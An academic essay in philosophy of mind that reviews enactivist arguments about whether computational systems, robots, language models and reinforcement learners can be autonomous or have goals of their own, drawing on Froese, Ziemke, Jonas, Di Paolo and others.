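Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a computational system can be autonomous in the enactive sense. They start with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its heater in another, the sensor affects the heater, but the heater doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the heater warms the air, the air affects the sensor, and the sensor controls the heater. This circuit has no natural beginning or end, so the observer chooses which part to call the input and which the output.

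They apply this to a Turing machine, the simple computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. What the head writes and where it moves affect what it reads next, so a physical Turing machine forms a closed loop with its tape. They also argue that the machine determines its own responses, because a differently built machine would respond differently to the same "0" on the tape.

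Enactivists now usually also require the system to be precarious, meaning that it would cease to exist if it stopped maintaining itself. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more, so its computing and its energy supply depend on each other. They claim only that this suggests a conceptual possibility, and they leave open whether the machine would have norms, purposes or individuality in the enactivists' sense.

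Froese and colleagues' argument about self-determination relies on a criterion that is too broad. They take it from Maturana, who held that every physical system responds according to its own structure, and illustrate it with a marble table that does not react to the touch of a finger. If a table meets the criterion, the criterion is as trivial as the behavioral tests they had criticized.

Their argument about closure has a similar weakness. Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, sympathizes with their aim but objects that the Turing machine is only behaviorally autonomous, because its head and tape do not build themselves, just as thermostats and houses do not. He says that closure in the stronger sense has to span at least two levels of organization. He tries to supply another level by arguing that a machine's program often returns to an earlier state, and so follows a closed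 path through its possible states. But his example of such a path is water that freezes and thaws, and returning to an earlier state does not produce or maintain anything.

In *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, Casper and Artese (2020) reply that enactivists require adaptivity as well as closure, and that a Turing machine is not adaptive. This reply holds for an ordinary Turing machine but is weaker for one that looks for energy when its supply runs low.

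Rubin and colleagues reject the comparison with feedback altogether. They follow the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described an organism as closed to efficient causation, meaning that it makes all the components that carry out production inside it, such as its enzymes, although its raw materials come from outside. A thermostat's loop regulates temperature but does not make a sensor or a heater. The energy-seeking machine does not meet Rosen's condition either, since it finds its fuel but does not make its head, tape or motors.

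Rosen also claimed that no computation could fully capture such an organization. Matteo Mossio and his coworkers disputed this in 2009 by describing a closed system in the lambda calculus, a formal language for computation. Rubin and colleagues answer that the model counts as computable only if computations are allowed to run forever. If computations must finish, they argue, the model faces Turing's halting problem, which is that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. They acknowledge that computer scientists widely accept the definition that allows endless computations, and they call their own conclusions provisional. Their objection is weak because the halting problem does not prevent anyone from running a particular program indefinitely, as operating systems do.

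Even if closure can be modeled on a computer, running the model would not make the computer closed. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, distinguish processes that can be described as computations from processes that are computations. Their example is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. An engineer can model it with an algorithm, but the governor itself works through its physical dynamics. Similarly, a computer could simulate a cell perfectly, but a factory would still have made the computer's chips. This doesn't rule out a closed machine that computes. If a machine's computations controlled equipment that kept rebuilding the whole machine, including that equipment, the machine would have a good claim to closure, but because of the rebuilding rather than the computation.

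### Language models

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the distinction more pressing because they behave far more flexibly than anything Froese and colleagues considered. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test them against three conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three. It has individuality because it produces and maintains itself. It has normativity because its self-production makes some chemicals good for it and others bad. It has interactional asymmetry because it regulates its own exchange with its surroundings according to those norms, so the bacterium, more than its environment, is the source of the action.

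They conclude that language models do not meet the individuality condition. A model does not produce or sustain itself, and people maintain the equipment it runs on. It is even hard to say what the individual would be. Candidates include the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which does not depend on the processing to exist.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models also lack normativity. Nothing a model does puts its existence at risk, and its developers choose the measure of error that shapes it in training. They add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted. This claim is out of date, because current models often catch and correct their own errors partway through a task. But their main argument does not depend on this claim, because a model that corrects itself is still applying standards that come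 from its training.

The evidence that language models show interactional asymmetry is mixed. A model responds to prompts and does not start an exchange by itself. But the text it produces becomes part of its next input, and developers have added memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the model more of a source of what happens, but they still classify language models as automata, which carry out complex operations without supervision but do not define their own identity or norms.

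Rubin and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about the agents of 2026. These agents act, observe the results and carry information from one session to the next, but their feedback loops do not rebuild the conditions that make them possible. In the 2007 terminology, they have gained much behavioral autonomy but no constitutive autonomy.

These verdicts depend on the conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that computationalists can call language models agents. Their own account also leaves some room for software, because it does not require individuality to be metabolic. A person also maintains an identity through habits, which sustain one another as the person acts on them. A software agent that keeps notes, acts on them and rewrites them in light of the results begins to form a similar circle. Enactivists could answer that the underlying model remains intact even if the agent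 stops doing this. But that objection relies on precariousness, which Varela's definition of closure did not require.

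## What an artificial system would need to have goals of its own

By 1997 Rodney Brooks suspected that the robotics he had helped to start was missing some organizing principle of living systems, because even insects still behaved more flexibly than any robot. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus called embodied AI a failure. He argued that things matter to people because of their bodies and motives, so programmers would have to give a machine a detailed model of a human body before anything could matter to it, and he saw no chance that they would.

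In the June paper on AI, Froese took both complaints as signs that robots had the wrong kind of body. Froese and Ziemke developed this into a reply to Dreyfus. They conceded that nobody could model even the simplest organism's body in full detail. But they thought such a model would be of little use, because a perfect copy of a body would not explain why having that body makes anything matter. They wanted to find the minimum conditions under which things matter to a system, and to study them in systems simple enough to build and analyze.

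### Why a sensorimotor loop is not enough

The thermostat that Stan Franklin credited with a concern keeps a room warm, but that goal comes from the people who made and set it. Froese and Ziemke call such goals extrinsic and reserve "intrinsic" for goals that a system generates itself.

Hans Jonas had made a similar point about torpedoes. In the early days of cybernetics, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behavior by negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between its present state and a target. A homing torpedo does this when it detects a ship and corrects its course toward it, and it destroys itself when it succeeds. Jonas did not think the torpedo was a whole that could own a purpose, because he found only sensing and movement in it, with nothing between them that was concerned about the outcome.

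Some roboticists tried to supply the missing concern. Domenico Parisi described a robot whose behavior was influenced by two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that the inputs help produce the behavior, but they regard talk of the robot's desire to drink as metaphor. They think Dreyfus's objection to facts and rules also applies to these inputs, because only an observer gives them meaning. The robot would behave the same if someone renamed the inputs "A" and "B."

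Renaming the signals does not distinguish the robot from an animal, however. An animal's hunger also depends on signals, from hormones and nerve cells, and renaming those would not change the animal's behavior either. The difference must therefore lie in the kind of system the signals belong to, and Froese and Ziemke looked for it in the way organisms exist.

### Jonas's argument from precariousness

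A robot remains the same robot while it is switched off, but an organism has to keep rebuilding itself from new matter and energy, and dies if it stops for good. Froese and Ziemke call the robot's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing."

Jonas inferred that an organism is concerned with its own continuation, because its existence depends on what it does and can end at any time. Events are then good or bad for the organism depending on whether they help it continue. A robot that persists regardless of what it does has nothing to be concerned about.

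The inference has a gap. A candle flame also has to keep burning to exist, but few people would say that it cares about going out. Froese and Ziemke can exclude the flame because they also require a system to produce itself as a distinct unit. This requirement identifies what the system preserves, but it does not explain why preservation should matter to the system. They acknowledge in a footnote that their claim does not follow by logical necessity and does not solve the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why there is anything it is like to be a creature. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

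Froese and Ziemke also appeal to experience, drawing on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. People know from their own lives that they are more than mechanisms, and they experience other animals as agents. Froese and Ziemke argue that anyone who accepts both kinds of evidence can reasonably assume that an animal's sensing and moving make up a world that the animal lives in. But many people now experience chatbots as agents too. To explain why this counts as evidence for animals and not for chatbots, Froese and Ziemke would have to point out that animals produce themselves. That would be circular, because the argument was supposed to support the importance of self-production.

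### Two requirements and two design principles

Froese and Ziemke turned this account into two principles for building artificial systems:

1. The system must be capable of generating its own identity at some level of description.
2. The system must be capable of actively regulating its sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint, which is a limit it has to stay within.

The first principle requires constitutive autonomy, which they consider necessary for a system to have goals of its own. The second requires adaptivity, which they consider necessary for sense-making, in which an agent evaluates its encounters by what they mean for its continued existence.

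They added adaptivity because self-production alone gives a system only one crude standard. A cell either produces itself or it does not, so everything that fails to destroy it is equally good. On that standard a starving cell is doing as well as a well-fed one. Ezequiel Di Paolo had proposed a remedy in 2005. He called the range of conditions that a system can survive its viability set. An adaptive system can, in at least some circumstances, do two things when it gets close enough to the edge of that range:

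1. It distinguishes tendencies that carry it toward the edge from tendencies that carry it away, and acts accordingly.
2. It weakens or reverses the dangerous tendencies, so that it does not arrive at the edge while still heading outward.

Suppose two simple organisms survive only while their energy level is between 20 and 80. Both start at 50 and lose 5 units a minute. The first merely tolerates the loss. It functions as well at 25 as it did at 50, but after six minutes it reaches 20 and dies. If it drifts into food after four minutes, when its level is 30, it survives by luck.

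The second organism responds when its energy is at or below 35 units and falling. It reaches 35 after three minutes and starts swimming toward food. Over the next four minutes its energy goes from 35 to 32, 31, 32 and back to 35. It has now been at 35 twice, but it needed to change course only the first time, so it has to detect whether its energy is rising or falling, as well as the level. If E is the energy level, the organism has to avoid reaching 20 while dE/dt is negative and 80 while dE/dt is positive.

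This gives the organism more than one standard. A faster loss takes more effort to reverse, so the organism can treat it as worse. Froese and Ziemke stress that the organism only has to monitor its own effort and does not need an independent picture of its surroundings.

David Kirsh pointed out that the same failure can require different remedies, which is a problem for robots without such a picture. An organism's energy might be falling because food is scarce or because its membrane is leaking, and swimming toward food only helps with the first problem. Froese and Ziemke reply by citing the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who showed that a system can adapt by randomly changing its own settings until it is stable again. The system doesn't need to diagnose the problem, but an organism that is running out of energy may not have time for many attempts.

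Froese later worked on another difficulty in a 2019 paper on "ultrafast cognition," listed on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work. The term refers to acts of sense-making that happen too quickly for an organism to monitor and regulate its movements centrally. If such acts are real, adaptivity cannot always consist in a central check on the organism's condition.

The second principle is easy to satisfy if anyone can choose the limit. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low detects a dangerous tendency and reverses it. Froese and Ziemke allow researchers to use chosen limits to study regulation, but they do not think these limits give a robot goals of its own. The limit would have to come from the system's production of itself, so having such goals depends mainly on the first principle.

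### The trouble with design and evolution

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem of enactive AI" because it seems to rule out the two most popular ways of making robots, explicit design and artificial evolution. An engineer who designs a robot explicitly determines its identity by arranging its parts. In artificial evolution, the experimenter still defines the individuals to be selected.

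They recommend that researchers design an environment in which an agent forms itself and then behaves well, rather than design the agent directly. They expect a practical benefit, because a system that maintains its whole organization would also repair the mechanism that maintains it. An ordinary regulating mechanism, such as one that holds a temperature steady, protects one quantity but not itself.

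The case against explicit design is weaker than Froese and Ziemke suggest. Elsewhere in the paper they say that whether a system is autopoietic depends on what kind of system it is, not on its origin. By that standard, a cell that chemists assembled molecule by molecule would qualify as soon as it began to rebuild itself. Building such a system may be impossibly difficult, but it would be consistent with the first principle.

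The phrase "at some level of description" also makes the principle more permissive than it looks. Froese and Ziemke discuss EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that break down organic matter in fuel cells. They deny that it has a metabolism like an organism's, because the need for energy is still a constraint that people imposed on it. But they imagine a version that gathers all its own food, so that its foraging would keep alive the microbes that power it. The robot would still not produce itself, but the cycle of foraging and energy production might count as an autonomous system. They acknowledge that nobody yet knew how to identify an autonomous system in such an abstract pattern of activity.

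### A rival definition of cognition

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued that self-production is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. In their definition, a system is cognitive if and only if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. They imagined a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. If it succeeds, it is cognitive by their definition, even though it does not produce itself. They also described a simple chemical system that, by their account, produced itself but did nothing that anyone could meaningfully call sensing or acting.

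Froese's June 2007 paper on autonomy had called this view useful, but he and Ziemke later rejected it. They imagined adding an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. Under the definition, the robot is cognitive while it happens to stay there and stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle. But crossing makes no difference to the robot, only to the experimenter who made the rule.

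This is a good objection to letting the experimenter choose any constraint, which Bourgine and Stewart deliberately allowed so that their definition could include nonliving systems. It is less effective against the original example. A fall from the table could break the robot whatever the experimenter thinks, so that constraint is not arbitrary in the way the middle line is. Bourgine and Stewart could have limited their definition to constraints of this kind. Froese and Ziemke would then need Jonas's argument again to argue that a system's survival matters only if the system is also responsible for its own existence.

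### What the experiments achieved

The best example of adaptivity that Froese and Ziemke discuss is a simulation by Di Paolo. He used artificial evolution to produce robots that approached a series of lights. He also selected the robots for keeping each simulated neuron's activity within a moderate range. If a neuron left that range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections.

Di Paolo then swapped each robot's left and right light sensors. At first the robots turned away from the lights, which pushed their neurons out of range and set off changes in the connections. In some robots, the changes continued until the neurons were stable and the robot was approaching lights again. These robots had never encountered reversed vision during their evolution, and they also adapted to several other new disruptions.

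Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and successful behavior was largely arbitrary, because a robot's neurons could in principle become stable while it kept avoiding the light. Di Paolo had also chosen the acceptable range himself, so the robots met only a weak version of the second principle.

Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki came closer to the first principle. They extended the 1974 simulation of a self-producing cell by letting pieces of its boundary move, join and drop out. In uniform surroundings the cell drifted at random. When one side had more raw material, the cell moved toward that side, because its boundary broke and was repaired more often on the opposite side. Round cells moved faster than spiky ones.

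Froese and Ziemke consider this a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, since the cell's movement came from self-repair and nobody had programmed it. That is generous, because the cell could not change how it moved when it was doing badly, so by their own second requirement it did not make sense of anything. A bacterium, by contrast, can regulate its separate mechanisms for sensing and swimming. Froese and Ziemke report that nobody had yet made an artificial system that satisfied both principles.

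They present their requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and they expected to add others as enactivists studied emotion and social life. They do not say that a computer model of a self-producing agent would itself be an agent. They use simulations as a kind of thought experiment, in which the results follow from the assumptions but researchers must run the program to learn the results.

### Froese's change of mind about language models

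Froese and Ziemke expected technology to contribute to the study of experience mainly through systems that involve a human user. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly proposes that artificial systems should evolve together with the humans who interact with them. But the most capable machines turned out to be large language models, which people trained on text and gave no precarious body.

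Froese remained skeptical for years. In a co-written 2019 essay, also listed on PhilPeople, he denied that deep neural networks fundamentally address the problem of meaning and again based meaning on the precarious existence of living individuals. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Durt, Froese and Fuchs explained the success of language models by the patterns in human language use. Those patterns already contain so much meaning that a model can produce meaningful text by reproducing them, without understanding the text or feeling anything.

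Froese has since changed his mind. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, his reply to a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, argues that enactivists must accept either that language models can make sense of things without a biological body, or that a system can use language competently without making sense of anything. He concedes that the models have overcome the commonsense knowledge problem in practice, which removes one of the main reasons for calling them mindless. He also fears that if competence is possible without sense-making, enactivists can no longer say that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. He therefore accepts language models as a new, nonbiological kind of sense-maker whose embodiment depends on technology.

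Froese may be overestimating how much enactivists would lose by taking the other option. Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, but flapping is still essential to how birds fly. Human language could likewise depend on lived experience, even if machines produce similar results without it. But enactivists who took this option would have to stop citing a machine's incompetence as evidence that it lacks a point of view.

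Froese's new position also conflicts with the paper he wrote with Ziemke. They said that nothing can make sense of its world unless it generates its own identity, which language models do not seem to do. Froese could drop this requirement or look for a self-sustaining process at some other level, as he and Ziemke did with EcoBot-II. He now wants enactivists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. He has also reexamined the older theory in a review of a new edition of Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. According to OIST's *ECSU updates (September 2026)*, the review treats the book as a thought experiment that pushes autopoietic closure until it fails.

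Other enactivists still hold the earlier view. *Large Models of What?* (2024) contrasts the activity of language models with the precarious, embodied way people take part in language. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Froese's former coauthor Durt still denies that the models understand meaning. He says they work only on the surrounding text, which he calls "co-text," and lack the wider context of human life. He grants that the text can make up for much of the missing context, because people wrote it while making sense of their world.

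### Reinforcement learning and the source of goals

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) approach the same problem from within AI. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. Rafiee and Sutton separate the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior from the question of whether the standards it uses are its own. Froese and Ziemke had treated the two questions together.

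A program that learns from labeled examples does neither, because people supply the correct answers. A thermostat or an autopilot continuously measures how far it is from a target, but someone else sets the target. A reinforcement learner can also take delayed consequences into account, and may learn that a step that makes things worse now leads to a better result later. Its designers still set its standards by writing the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the systems that imitate human examples, although developers now also train many of these models with reinforcement learning.

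Some researchers have tried to make an artificial agent's standards less dependent on its designers, for example by rewarding it for learning to predict or control its surroundings better, or by letting it build new goals from its experience. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress but conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized," because no agent's standards arise from its own organization. This reason is close to Froese and Ziemke's first principle, although Rafiee and Sutton do not cite them.

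They do not require the agent to be biological, and they leave open whether an artificial agent would have to maintain its battery, its hardware or its learned competence, and whether its body could be a set of software tools. Froese and Ziemke had already rejected the battery as a candidate, because a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. Learned competence is more promising. Neural networks can lose old skills as they learn new ones, so an agent that never stopped learning might have to keep working to remain what it was. But as long as its developers can save a copy and restore it at any time, the agent's existence does not depend on its own activity in the way Jonas thought an organism's does.
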